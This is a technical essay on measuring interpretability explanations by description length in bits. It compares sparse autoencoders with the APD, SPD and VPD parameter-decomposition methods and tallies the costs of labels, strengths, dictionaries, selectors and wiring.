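hierarchy: H(p(A)) + p(A) × H(p(B)/p(A)),

where H(p) is now the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The hierarchy is always shorter, although it has a higher L0, because a bird activates two latents instead of one. The saving can be tiny. If 10 percent of inputs contain an animal and half of those contain a bird, the hierarchy takes 0.569 bits and the separate latents 0.573.

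Latents in both toy models are either on or off, and including their strengths can reverse the result. In the bird example, a hierarchy that sends an 8-bit strength for "bird" as well as for "animal" must send an additional strength on 5 percent of inputs. This adds 0.4 bits per input, a hundred times what the hierarchy saves. Splitting A and B saves a strength whenever both are present, which favors the split even when the features are independent, provided one number can represent both strengths without loss of accuracy. Ayonrinde and colleagues' conclusions about splitting and nesting therefore hold for features that are on or off, and may not carry over to latents with finely graded strengths.

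Standard training would not find nested latents, where one is active only when another is. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary never contains such a pair unless the two latents point in exactly the same direction. Training removes the nesting by splitting the broad latent or by keeping it inactive where the narrow one is active. In an SAE for GPT-2, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs drawn from 3,700 latents and found no violations of this condition on text like the training data. Some pairs did violate it on French and German text and on computer code. A comparison of ordinary SAEs by description length therefore excludes the hierarchies that the measure is supposed to reward.

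### Experiments with digits and images

The idea of choosing a dictionary by its total information predates Ayonrinde and colleagues' scheme. In a note in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Anthropic's interpretability team proposed defining features as the simplest factorization of a network's activations. The factorization is A ≈ SD, where A is a table of activations, S a table of latent strengths and D the dictionary. The team calculated the total information in S and D by sorting each table's entries into a histogram with 100 bins and summing −log₂ of the entries' probabilities. They tested this on artificial data made by projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. As the dictionary grew, the curve of error against total information turned back where the number of latents matched the true number of features. The team wrote that finding such "bounces" in real data would be significant evidence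 that there are real features to find.

Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the largest acceptable error.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and sparsities that stay within it.
3. Round the strengths as coarsely as the error limit allows.
4. Add up the entropies of the rounded latents.
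5. Select the SAE with the smallest total.

They set the limit at a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images and usually trained for more than 1,000 passes through the data. About 5 bits per strength were enough, since rounding to that precision changed the error by only about 0.0001.

Narrow dictionaries with many active latents had long descriptions because they included so many strengths, and their latents looked like small spots or fragments. Very wide dictionaries with few active latents also had long descriptions, because each label needed more bits, and their latents resembled whole digits from the training set. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

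This is encouraging but limited evidence. A minimum at some middle width is expected whenever one part of the bit count rises with width and another falls, whether or not the data have a true number of features. Anthropic's team knew that number for its artificial data and could check that the curve turned there, but nobody can make that check for MNIST. The MNIST result is interesting because the latents at the minimum looked sensible, though the MNIST team judged this by eye on a single simple data set. They did not train SAEs on a language model or test whether the curves of different SAEs cross. If the curves crossed, which SAE was better would depend on the error limit. When a reader asked about this, the team replied that they expected crossings if every strength had the same number of bits.

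The most substantial later use, again on images, is *Structuring Sparsity*, in which Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs with dictionaries whose units are blocks of several directions, using activations from the vision model DINOv3. A block can represent a feature that varies in more than one way, such as the angle of a curve. To choose an error limit, they gradually degraded the activations and measured the effect on three tasks. Image classification and segmentation were hardly affected as long as about 80 percent of the variance remained, while depth estimation required about 90 percent.

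The description length counts the bits needed to specify which directions or blocks are active, their strengths, each token's share of the dictionary, and any correction needed to bring the error down to the limit. Including the correction makes dictionaries of unequal accuracy comparable. Blocks save bits mainly on labels, because one label covers a whole block. Naming 48 active directions out of 16,384 takes about 469 bits, whereas naming 12 active blocks out of 4,096, with four directions in each, takes about 115. Both methods still require 48 strengths.

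With an error limit of 20 percent, blocks gave shorter descriptions than SAEs at every dictionary width and sparsity that Fel and colleagues tried. The best blocks had two to four dimensions. Accuracy alone could not have identified this size, because it kept improving as blocks grew. In a separate measurement, blocks with room for 16 dimensions used about three on average, which is consistent with this size. The experiment is a useful precedent for comparing rival units because it ranks two kinds without taking either one's sparsity as the standard. However, the two kinds are similar, since both describe the same activation vectors as sums of directions. The same message format therefore suits both, and the error is measured as a share of variance instead of a change in the network's predictions.

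*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the simple formula outside interpretability, to messages that AI agents exchange as activation vectors. It counts 12 bits for each label in a dictionary of 4,096. The experiments do not compare the sparse code with other compression methods at the same number of bits, so they cannot establish whether it is an efficient way to send such messages.

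### Two messages for one activation

Researchers usually explain an activation by running it through an SAE to get a set of active latents and then describing each latent in words, often with the help of a language model. One objection is that this procedure is incoherent, because the same dictionary can give several equally good sets of latents for one activation, and their descriptions can disagree.

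Suppose the dictionary contains directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, where f₃ = f₂ − 3f₁ (ignoring the usual rescaling to length 1). Then

f₁ + f₂ = 4f₁ + f₃.

Each side uses two latents and gives exactly the same vector, so we can't use L0 or error to choose between them. The two explanations would be equivalent if the verbal descriptions were perfect, but real descriptions are imprecise, and those of f₂ and f₃ may have nothing in common. In practice, researchers accept whichever set of latents the encoder produces, though a different encoder for the same dictionary could have produced the other one.

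The proposed repair is to choose the set with the shorter message. If f₁ has strength 1 on a quarter of the inputs where it is active and strength 4 on one in 64, stating a strength of 1 takes 2 bits and stating a strength of 4 takes 6. With everything else equal, the message for f₁ + f₂ is 4 bits shorter. The repair works only with the code based on probabilities, because both messages take 44 bits under the simple formula.

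This makes the choice less arbitrary but doesn't settle it. The probabilities come from the strengths that some encoder has already assigned, so an encoder that usually chose 4f₁ + f₃ would make that combination common and therefore short to encode. Finding the shortest message is also hard. Fel and colleagues note that choosing the best active set is in general an NP-hard problem, for which no efficient method is known. Even a unique shortest message would not show that the network treats the activation as a sum of those two directions.

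### What the code describes

The 1,100 bits in the main example describe 768 numbers at one place in GPT-2 for one token. They don't describe how earlier layers computed those numbers or what later layers do with them. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the error limit to apply to the increase in cross-entropy instead of the activations, but that test uses the original network's later layers, and the bit count doesn't include a description of them.

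Adding more SAEs does not close this gap. An SAE after each of GPT-2's 12 blocks would take 13,200 bits per token in total at the same rate. Much of this would be repetition, because each block adds to a running vector instead of replacing it. The receiver would have an approximate record of the vector at 12 points but not the rule for getting from one point to the next, which is in the network's weights.

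## Counting the bits in a parameter-decomposition explanation

Parameter decomposition describes a network's weights. For each input, the sender lists the pieces of weight that the network needs. A receiver who already has all the pieces adds up the listed ones and runs the simpler network that results. Researchers have developed three such methods: Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), both from 2025, and adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), from 2026, which produced the 38,912 subcomponents mentioned earlier. All three aim for a short description of the weights in use on an average input. During training, they minimize substitutes for the description's length instead of calculating it, and the substitutes have changed from one method to the next.

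### The ideal count

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced APD. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and write it as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component has an entry for every weight in the network, so it can act in several layers at once. The components should add up to θ, the network should need few of them on any one input, and each should be simple. Adding up to θ is not enough, because a neuron-by-neuron description also does that, but Braun and colleagues consider it needlessly long, and its parts mix unrelated roles.

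To express these aims in bits, they first suppose that every component is a single rank-one matrix. For each input, the sender states every component's attribution, a number that measures its effect on the output, to a precision of α bits. Stating all C attributions takes Cα bits. If most of them are zero, it takes fewer bits to list only the nonzero ones, each with a label, at log₂ C + α bits per active component. With 1,024 components, of which 20 are active, and 8 bits per attribution, the full list takes 8,192 bits and the shorter one 20 × (10 + 8) = 360. This is the simple SAE formula with attributions in place of strengths.

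Some operations need more than one rank-one matrix. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it, and rotating vectors within a plane, for example, takes a matrix of rank two. Suppose two rank-one pieces are always active together. As separate components they cost 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits whenever they are active. As one component they share a label and cost 10 + 2 × 8 = 26. The general formula is

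L(x) = sum over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank),

where the rank is the total over all the matrices in which the component acts. The label term rewards having few active components, and the rank term rewards having simple ones.

How finely to divide a network depends on α, which the formula does not set. If α is zero, rank adds nothing to the description length, and the shortest description has a single component that contains the whole network. This description takes zero bits, since a list of one item needs no labels. If α is very large, merging two pieces makes the description longer unless they are always active together, because the sender must spend bits on both whenever either is active. Braun and colleagues therefore treat α as a setting for the resolution of the decomposition. It was originally a number of bits, but in practice a researcher chooses it to get components of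 a useful size.

### The substitutes in APD

Training by gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly as the weights change. The number of active components and the rank of a matrix both move in jumps, so APD replaces them. It has three training losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
- The minimality loss is the error in the output when the network runs on only the k components with the largest attributions. APD estimates the attributions from gradients, which predict how the output would respond to a small change in each component.
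- The simplicity loss adds up powers of the active components' singular values, which are the sizes of the perpendicular rank-one pieces that make up a matrix. With a power of ½, one singular value of 1 costs 1, while two of ½ cost about 1.41, so the loss favors low rank.

The ideal formula counts the active components needed for a good output, whereas APD's minimality loss fixes their number at k and optimizes the output. That is a reasonable way to find one point on a frontier, but someone has to choose k before knowing how many mechanisms the network uses. The simplicity loss is flawed in a different way because it rewards shrinking the weights as well as simplifying them. Reducing a singular value from 4 to 1 halves its contribution to the loss, from 2 to 1, although the rank stays the same.

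*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists further problems with APD. APD recovers the right parts of small test networks only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component. APD also needs too much memory for large networks, because every component is as big as the network. The language model that VPD later decomposed has about 28 million weights in its attention and MLP layers, so a thousand APD components would contain about 28 billion numbers.

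### Rank-one pieces and random masks

SPD's units are subcomponents, each a rank-one piece of a single matrix. A subcomponent of a 768 × 3,072 matrix consists of two vectors, with 3,840 numbers in total. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which allows for networks that perform more operations in a layer than the layer has dimensions. SPD drops the simplicity loss because every subcomponent has rank one, and it leaves grouping subcomponents into larger components to a later step.

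SPD also replaces gradient attributions with causal importance. A small network for each subcomponent predicts its causal importance, g, from how far the incoming activations point along the subcomponent's input direction. Training tests these predictions by scaling each subcomponent by a random mask between g and 1. If g is 0 but the output depends on the subcomponent, some masks will change the output, and training will raise g. Each training step draws new masks, so training covers many combinations of partial removals. One draw per step was enough.

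SPD penalizes the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, where p is positive, to push the importances down. Without this penalty, every g could be 1, and SPD would never remove anything. The full method has four losses: this penalty, the faithfulness loss from APD, the output error with masks in every matrix, and the output error with masks in one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.

The penalty on g is harder to lower by splitting units than a similar penalty on an SAE's latent strengths would be. With p = 2, replacing a latent of strength 1 with two identical latents of strength ½ would cut the SAE's penalty from 1 to ½. But splitting an essential subcomponent in half doubles the penalty on g. Causal importance measures whether the network needs a piece, regardless of the piece's size, and the network still needs both halves, so each has an importance of about 1.

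The message for one input is also simpler than in APD. If the receiver keeps every listed subcomponent at full strength, the sender only has to send their labels. The receiver can compute how strongly each one responds by running the network on the text, so the message doesn't need to include strengths, as it would for an SAE. In the 2026 language model, naming 205 of 9,972 subcomponents takes 205 × 13.3 ≈ 2,720 bits per token, or about 1,440 if the message leaves out their order. If the receiver uses fractional importances as masks, the sender has to send those too. Both totals assume that the receiver already has the subcomponents and that the sender knows which ones to list. In VPD, working out which ones to list takes a separate network several times larger than the model.

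### The five losses in VPD

When Bushnaq and colleagues moved from test networks to a language model, they found that random masks were not strict enough. VPD therefore adds adversarial removal to the training, along with a penalty on subcomponents that are active too often. It has five losses:

| Loss | What it penalizes | What it buys | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Output error under the most harmful masks an optimizer can find | Inactive subcomponents that are removable in any combination | 0.5 |
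| Stochastic reconstruction | Output error under random masks | Good accuracy on average, and training that does not stall early | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ | Few active subcomponents per token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Frequent activity, at a rate that rises with frequency | Subcomponents that each have one role | 0.0001 |
| Remainder size | The squared difference between the original matrices and the sum of their subcomponents | Subcomponents that add up to the original weights | 10,000,000 |

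Both reconstruction losses measure error by KL divergence and apply masks to a random selection of the 24 matrices at each step. SPD's two kinds of test, one layer and all layers, are special cases of this. The optimizer keeps its masks from one batch of text to the next and improves them three times per step, because searching for the worst masks from scratch at every step would be slow.

The power p in the importance penalty falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the penalty when p is 2 and 0.16 when p is 0.4, while an importance of 1 adds 1 at either value. The penalty is therefore easy to optimize at first and ends closer to a count of active subcomponents.

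The remainder is the part of each matrix that the subcomponents leave out. VPD treats it as always inactive, so it could store information without adding to the number of active units, and unlike a subcomponent it can have any rank. It therefore needs its own loss. In principle the reconstruction losses should stop it from affecting the output, since it can be removed along with everything else inactive when they are computed. In practice those losses never reach zero, so Bushnaq and colleagues also penalize the remainder's size.

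A description length has to be calculated from the finished decomposition, because the weighted total of the five losses does not measure it. That total was 24.62 at the end of training. The remainder loss contributed about 24 because of its very large weight, while the importance and frequency losses together contributed about 0.2. Changing the loss weights would give a different decomposition, with a different description length and error.

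A single VPD decomposition also gives limited control over description length because most causal importances are close to 0 or 1. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training the selector to predict, for each subcomponent, how much accuracy a user would have to give up before dropping it became worthwhile. One decomposition could then give descriptions ranging from short and rough to long and exact.

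### Why frequent activity might cost bits

SPD had assumed that a rank-one piece is simple enough. But two unrelated operations can share one. If they write to the same direction u and read from different directions v₁ and v₂, then

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ,

which is again a rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where a subcomponent played one role when the incoming activations pointed along v and another when they pointed the opposite way. They also cite a theoretical network that fits 64 small circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. Its circuits form groups of eight that can merge into single rank-one pieces.

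The importance penalty gives no reason to separate such operations. Suppose each is active on 100 tokens and they are never active together. A combined subcomponent is active on 200 tokens, and two separate ones are active on 100 each, so the total is 200 either way. If the operations sometimes coincided, the combined version would even score better. The frequency penalty charges a subcomponent that is active on N tokens in a batch roughly

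N × log₂(1 + N).

The combined subcomponent then costs about 1,530 and the separate ones about 1,332 in total, so separation pays.

Bushnaq and colleagues motivate the logarithm by asking how precisely a sender has to state each subcomponent. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Stating each number in a subcomponent with b bits leaves a rounding error of about δ = a₁2^(−b), where a₁ is a constant. Every additional bit halves the error.
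2. On a token where the subcomponent is active, a small error δ raises the KL divergence by about a₂δⁿ, where a₂ is another constant and n is a whole number. On other tokens it has no effect.
3. Over N active tokens, the total increase is N × a₂ × a₁ⁿ × 2^(−nb).
4. Keeping this total below a limit ε requires

b > (1/n) log₂ N + (1/n) log₂(a₂/ε) + log₂ a₁.

Only the first term depends on N, the number of times the subcomponent is active, so the bits per number grow with the logarithm of N. If the explanation matches the network exactly before rounding, the divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so n is normally 2. Each doubling of N then adds half a bit per number, and a subcomponent that is active 1,000 times as often as another needs about 5 more bits per number. Since these bits are counted each time the subcomponent is active, the total number of bits grows as N log₂ N.

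The last step is weaker than the others because it counts the subcomponent's bits again on every token where the subcomponent is active. If the sender transmits the dictionary once, each subcomponent's bits are counted only once, and the part of the description length that depends on frequency grows as log₂ N. A combined subcomponent that is active 200 times then takes fewer bits than two that are active 100 times each, so the argument for splitting no longer holds.

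Counting a subcomponent's bits every time it is used does not justify the formula either, if the sender can divide the permitted error freely among subcomponents. The argument above gives every subcomponent the same limit ε. But if one subcomponent is active twice as often as another, an extra bit of precision on it adds twice as many bits to the total and prevents twice as much error, so the error prevented per bit is the same. The shortest description therefore states all subcomponents to the same precision, and the logarithm of N drops out. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the penalty largely by trial and error and doubt that it is the best choice. It is safer to treat the penalty as a training device that separates unrelated operations than as a count of bits.

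### Grouping subcomponents

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, perhaps in different matrices. APD's components could span the whole network from the start, while SPD and VPD have to assemble them afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the grouping that minimizes

L = Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + α × rankᵢ),

where k is the number of groups and sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i is active. A group counts as active if any of its members has a causal importance above 0.01. They approximate its rank by the number of subcomponents in it.

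Take k = 10,000 and two subcomponents that are each active on 100 tokens, 90 of them shared. Apart, they appear in 200 entries, each costing 13.3 bits for a label plus α for one unit of rank. Merged, they are active on 100 + 100 − 90 = 110 tokens, and each entry costs 13.3 + 2α. The merger changes the total by

110 × (13.3 + 2α) − 200 × (13.3 + α) = −90 × 13.3 + 20α.

Merging saves 90 labels but adds 20 units of rank, because on 20 tokens the description includes a subcomponent that the network did not need. It shortens the description overall if α is below about 60.

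The count for the merged group has to be the number of tokens on which *either* subcomponent is active. The formula that Bushnaq and colleagues print for the change in cost is ambiguous on this point. It uses a symbol that they define as the number of tokens on which *both* are active, which is 90 here. With 90 in place of 110, the change would be −110 × 13.3 − 20α, so merging would pay at any α, and the rank term would reward it instead of limiting it. Their verbal definition of an active group requires 110. So does the rule they give for choosing α, which says that merging two equally frequent subcomponents pays when

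α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ k / 2),

where c is the share of one's active tokens on which the other is active too. With c = 0.9, this again gives about 60.

The example ignores that merging two groups also slightly shortens every other label. Going from 10,000 groups to 9,999 saves about 0.00014 bits per label. If all 10,000 subcomponents are active on 100 tokens each, that adds up to 144 bits and raises the threshold from 60 to 67. The effect is a bigger problem for rare subcomponents. In the same data, with α = 60, merging two that are active once each and never together adds 2 × 60 = 120 bits of rank and saves 144 bits of labels, so the code would combine two unrelated subcomponents. All labels have the same length, so a rare group lengthens them as much as a common one does. Giving shorter labels to more frequent groups would largely remove the incentive to merge rare ones.

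Searching every possible grouping is impossible, so the method starts with each subcomponent alone and merges two groups at a time. It ranks all pairs by how much merging them would change the description length, then picks one at random, with a strong preference for the best few. It continues until only one group remains, then goes back to the point where further merging stopped shortening the description. The method considers only activity at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism that works across several tokens. In an attention layer, for example, one subcomponent may act on the token that receives information and its partner on the token that supplies it.

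In APD, α was the number of bits for an attribution, but Bushnaq and colleagues now use it to weight two kinds of message. They imagine one receiver who already has the dictionary and gets a description of the whole data set, so labels are enough. A second receiver has no dictionary and gets a description of a single input, so the sender has to transmit the active weights themselves, in a message whose length is proportional to their rank. α is how much the researcher cares about the second message relative to the first.

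Counting the bits in each subcomponent literally would make α very large. The smallest subcomponents in Bushnaq and colleagues' model each consist of two vectors of 768 numbers, which take 24,576 bits at 16 bits per number. With α that large, two equally frequent subcomponents would have to coincide on more than 99.97 percent of their active tokens before merging them shortened the description. The 205 subcomponents active on an average token would take between 5 and 13 million bits, compared with about 1,440 for their labels. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully. They found most subcomponents interpretable by themselves and seldom used the groups, so the quality of the clustering is largely untested.

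### Whether weights divide into mechanisms

All of these counts assume that a network's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms, and that the mechanisms it does not need for a given input can be removed without changing the output. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity. It could be false even for a network that contains distinct mechanisms.

A counterexample needs only a matrix that multiplies every two-dimensional vector by 5. Suppose the network uses the plane to represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

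v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

If each feature gets its own rank-one piece (5v₁v₁ᵀ and so on), each piece gives the right answer for its own feature, but the three pieces add up to a matrix that multiplies by 7.5 instead of 5. Scaling them down by a third corrects the sum, but the first piece then turns v₁ into 3.33v₁, and the other two have to supply the remaining 1.67v₁. No piece can then be removed, even when only one feature is present. A transcoder does not face this restriction, because its latents do not have to add up to the original weights.

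Defenders of parameter decomposition reply that the matrix is one mechanism of rank two. They argue that a mechanism should correspond to something a researcher could remove from the weights. No change to the matrix can remove its treatment of v₁ and leave the other two alone. Since v₁ = −(v₂ + v₃), any matrix that multiplies v₂ and v₃ by 5 does the same to v₁. Description length supports the reply. A thousand features in the same plane would need a thousand pieces with four numbers each, or 4,000 numbers to describe a matrix that has four. The reply resolves this example, but it implies that features and mechanisms are different things. The parameter decomposition has one component, which is always active, where an SAE could have three latents.

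Nonlinear neurons raise a harder problem. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, one mechanism contributes 1.5 to that input, and an unrelated one contributes −0.3. The output is 0.2. Removing the unrelated mechanism raises the output to 0.5, so the test would classify that mechanism as necessary, although it only causes interference. Every neuron that serves several mechanisms could have this problem unless the weights had a special structure that prevented it.

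There are theoretical reasons to think networks might have such a structure. In mathematical models of how a network could run more circuits than it has neurons, the circuits' weights add up to the network's weights, and interference between the circuits stays small. Braun and colleagues also found that removing random combinations of inactive components from one of their small test networks had little effect on its output. Neither result shows that language models work this way, and VPD's decomposition of a language model fails when the search for harmful masks is strong enough.

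A comparison of description lengths can be fair even if the assumption is false. If a network's weights do not divide neatly, a parameter decomposition will need more active subcomponents to reach a given accuracy, or will have a larger error at a given length, and either would put it in a worse position on the plot. The assumption matters more for interpreting a good result, since a short list of removable subcomponents is evidence of separate mechanisms only if mechanisms combine roughly as assumed.

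### Short weights and short computations

Even an exact count of the bits in the active weights would not measure how subcomponents interact, which researchers also want to know. Suppose ten subcomponents are active in an MLP layer. In one network, each feeds its own neuron. In another, all ten feed the same ten neurons, and each neuron's output depends on how their contributions combine. The two descriptions have the same number of labels and the same total rank, but the first layer has ten separate operations to explain, while the second has 45 pairs of subcomponents that may interact at each neuron.

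Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this gap when they call the length of the weights in use "merely a proxy measure" for the length of the computation. Their preliminary tests, which they consider far from conclusive, suggest that subcomponents interact more simply than in the worst case. The graphs they draw to explain particular predictions show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given text, but nobody can compute the network's output from such a graph without the original model. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is and regard finding one as an open problem.

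## Putting different units on one scale of bits

The GPT-2 SAE described earlier takes 1,405 bits per token and VPD's decomposition of a four-layer model takes about 1,440, but the two totals cover different things. Only the SAE total includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the latents. Counting the order in both gives 1,405 and 2,720 bits; leaving it out of both gives about 1,100 and 1,440. The SAE total also includes a strength for each active unit, which the VPD total omits, and neither total includes the network that selects the active units. A fair comparison must count the same items for every kind of unit, and both decompositions must replace the same parts of the same network.

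### How much one unit contains

Counting active units treats them all as the same size. The table below gives the size of one unit of each kind in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. That model has activation vectors of 768 coordinates and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. The table omits single-number offsets.

| Unit | Numbers in one unit | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | 1,536 | Detect a direction and write it back |
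| Neuron | 1,536 | Input weights and output weights |
| Transcoder latent | 1,536 | Input weights and output weights |
| Cross-layer transcoder latent | 1,536 to 3,840 | Input weights, and output weights for each layer it writes to |
| Attention subcomponent | 1,536 | Read one direction and write another |
| MLP subcomponent | 3,840 | Read one direction and write another |

Units of equal size can perform different amounts of the network's computation. A neuron or a transcoder latent performs a complete step, because it combines its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result. A subcomponent is purely linear, so the equivalent step in an MLP layer takes at least one subcomponent from each of the layer's two matrices (7,680 numbers in total), plus the neurons between them. An SAE latent performs no step of the network's computation.

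One of Bushnaq and colleagues' three sparsity counts is the number of active weights, which corrects for size but does not account for this difference in function or for reuse. Stating an MLP subcomponent in full takes 61,440 bits at 16 bits per number, but a receiver who already has the subcomponent needs only a label of about 13 bits.

### The full list of costs

A complete description of what a network does would cover six items:

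- **The names of the active units.** Comparisons by L0 leave out the length of the labels.
- **Their strengths.** The SAE code includes them, while parameter decomposition leaves the receiver to compute them.
- **The dictionary.** Ayonrinde and colleagues neglect it as a one-time cost, and Bushnaq and colleagues leave it out of their grouping formula for the same reason.
- **The selector.** Neither formula includes it.
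- **The wiring**, or which units act on which others. Codes for SAEs and for parameter decompositions both leave it out.
- **The nonlinearities**, or how several influences on the same neuron or attention score combine. Almost everyone treats these as part of a network that the receiver already has.

Omitting an item does not change a ranking if the item adds the same number of bits to every explanation. For example, VPD does not decompose the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and back. That matrix contains about 39 million numbers, more than half of the model, but every explanation of the remaining layers needs it. Including it would leave the differences in bits between explanations unchanged, though it would make any percentage reduction in length smaller.

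Wiring does differ between explanations, and Gauderis and colleagues include it in their measure, which adds the bits needed to describe a diagram of the model to the bits needed to describe its components. Their example is a linear classifier that takes 64 inputs and scores two animals and two colors. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram takes 16. Drawn as a single box, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into three connected boxes lowers the total to 1,824, because the extra boxes and wires take fewer bits than the weights they eliminate. Removing an unneeded connection from the animal pathway to the color scores lowers the total to 1,744.

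For VPD, the wiring adds no bits because a receiver who has the dictionary can compute it from the weights, but there is still a lot of it. An attention layer uses a query matrix and a key matrix to compute a score for how much each token should draw on each earlier one. Bushnaq and colleagues show that this score is a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The second of the model's four layers has only 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, but these form 720 pairs. A pair's strength can differ between the layer's six attention heads and can change with the distance between the tokens.

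The nonlinearities also take few bits to state, since one short formula covers every neuron in the model. But summaries that leave them out can mislead. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs represent one subcomponent's influence on another with a single number, calculated from how the target would respond to a small change in the source. If an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change has almost no effect, and the number understates the effect of removing the source entirely. Counting the graph's nodes and edges would therefore give the length of an incomplete description.

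### What VPD costs

Bushnaq and colleagues published enough sizes to calculate the number of bits for most of these items. The totals below are calculated from those sizes at 16 bits per number and do not appear in their work.

| Item | Size | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Active subcomponents, named one by one | 205 of 9,972 | about 2,720 per token |
| Active subcomponents, named as a set | 205 of 9,972 | about 1,440 per token |
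| Live subcomponents | 15 to 38 million numbers | 0.25 to 0.61 billion, once |
| The original 24 matrices | 28 million numbers | 0.45 billion, once |
| Causal-importance network | about 540 million numbers | 8.6 billion, once |

The size of the live dictionary is uncertain because an MLP subcomponent contains two and a half times as many numbers as an attention subcomponent, and the published totals do not separate the two. The 9,972 live subcomponents could contain anywhere from 15 million numbers, if all were in attention layers, to 38 million, if all were in MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues give separate counts for the second layer's attention matrices, and that layer's dictionary comes to 2.4 million numbers, about a third of the 7.1 million in the original matrices. The first layer has so many live subcomponents that its dictionary contains at least 7.2 million numbers, slightly more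 than the matrices it describes. The whole model's dictionary could be either shorter or longer than the weights.

The number of live subcomponents also depends on how "live" is defined. The figure of 9,972 counts those with an average causal importance above one in a million. When Bushnaq and colleagues counted those active at least once per million tokens, they found roughly 6,500 to 7,000. With 7,000, naming the active set would take about 1,330 bits per token instead of 1,440. A code that gave shorter labels to more frequently active subcomponents would reduce this further. For example, one key subcomponent in the last layer is causally important on almost every token, so reporting it conveys little information, but a fixed-length label uses 13 bits for it each time.

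The causal-importance network is by far the largest item. Its first step uses 57 million weights to compress the 27,648 activations that enter the 24 matrices. Its eight layers contain another 403 million weights, and its output step uses 80 million to produce one number for each of the 38,912 original subcomponents. Altogether, the network is about 19 times the size of the matrices it helps to explain.

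These large totals still matter even though the sender transmits them only once. Spread over the roughly 13 billion tokens of VPD's training, the selector adds about 0.7 bits per token and the dictionary less than 0.05, compared with 1,440 for the names. But the original matrices, spread the same way, would add less than 0.04 bits per token. If we can ignore whatever is sent only once, we can also ignore the bits needed to send the unexplained network, which reproduces its own outputs perfectly. And someone who wants to explain a single passage of 512 tokens can't spread the totals so widely. For that passage, even the smallest estimate for the dictionary comes to nearly half a million bits per token.

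### Transmitting what happened and predicting what will happen

Whether an explanation should include its selector depends on what the receiver has to do with the explanation. Suppose the sender has already run the network on a text and wants to tell the receiver which units were active. The receiver needs the dictionary and a list of the active units' names, with their strengths if the units require them. The selector adds no bits to the description in this task because only the sender uses it.

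In the prediction task, the receiver must predict what the network will do on a new text, with no further messages. The receiver must work out which units will be active, so the selector is part of the explanation. The names and strengths add no bits, because the receiver can compute them. Adding the selector's bits to those for the names would count the same information twice. L0, the quantity on the horizontal axis of most published comparisons, therefore has no direct effect on description length in this task.

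The three main kinds of unit need very different selectors. A rule such as "keep the 200 with the largest activations" is enough to select neurons, and it uses input weights that the dictionary already contains. The neuron weights in the four-layer model are the original MLP matrices, which contain 19 million numbers. A transcoder's selector is its encoder, which makes up half of each latent's numbers. Four transcoders, one per layer with 4,096 latents each, would contain 25 million numbers in total, somewhat more than the MLP layers they replace.

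VPD's selector differs in its inputs as well as its size. It needs the original network's activations, so the receiver would have to run that network on the new text first. That run would already give the exact output, so the decomposition could add nothing to the prediction. In its present form, VPD identifies which weights mattered in a computation the network has already performed. This is still useful to researchers, who normally have the network. But VPD's 1,440 bits per token measure only its success at transmission, and a claim that it predicts the network from a short description would need other evidence.

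A much smaller selector is possible in principle, but it would not reproduce the causal importances. The receiver could keep a subcomponent whenever the incoming activations point far enough along its input direction, which would take one threshold per subcomponent, or about 10,000 numbers. But Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a subcomponent can respond strongly to the activations and still have a low importance, because later parts of the network suppress its effect. The threshold rule uses only the incoming activations, so it would have to either keep more subcomponents or produce a larger error.

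Prediction length alone would also favor the original network over many of its explanations. The transcoders in the example above have more numbers than the MLP layers and reproduce them less accurately, so the MLP layers are better on both measures. The same is true of any dictionary with more latents than the layer has neurons. This is another form of the earlier problem of the short but unreadable description. It's a good reason to report both the bits each explanation needs per token and the bits it needs once, since a single total doesn't show how much depends on the number of tokens.

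### Why the two terms should not be added

The two-part code would rank explanations by their length plus the bits needed to correct their errors. For a language model's outputs, it nearly always selects an explanation that explains none of them.

Suppose the data consist of one token at each position, sampled from the network's output distribution. Without an explanation, a receiver can assign equal probability to every token in the vocabulary. With 50,277 tokens, identifying the sampled one then takes log₂ 50,277 ≈ 15.6 bits. An explanation can save at most that much per token, but naming one subcomponent takes about 13 bits and naming two takes more than 26. VPD's explanation takes 1,440 bits to name subcomponents and about 4 to correct errors, if its loss on real text is a guide to its loss on sampled tokens. The total is about 1,444 bits, compared with 15.6 for the uniform guess.

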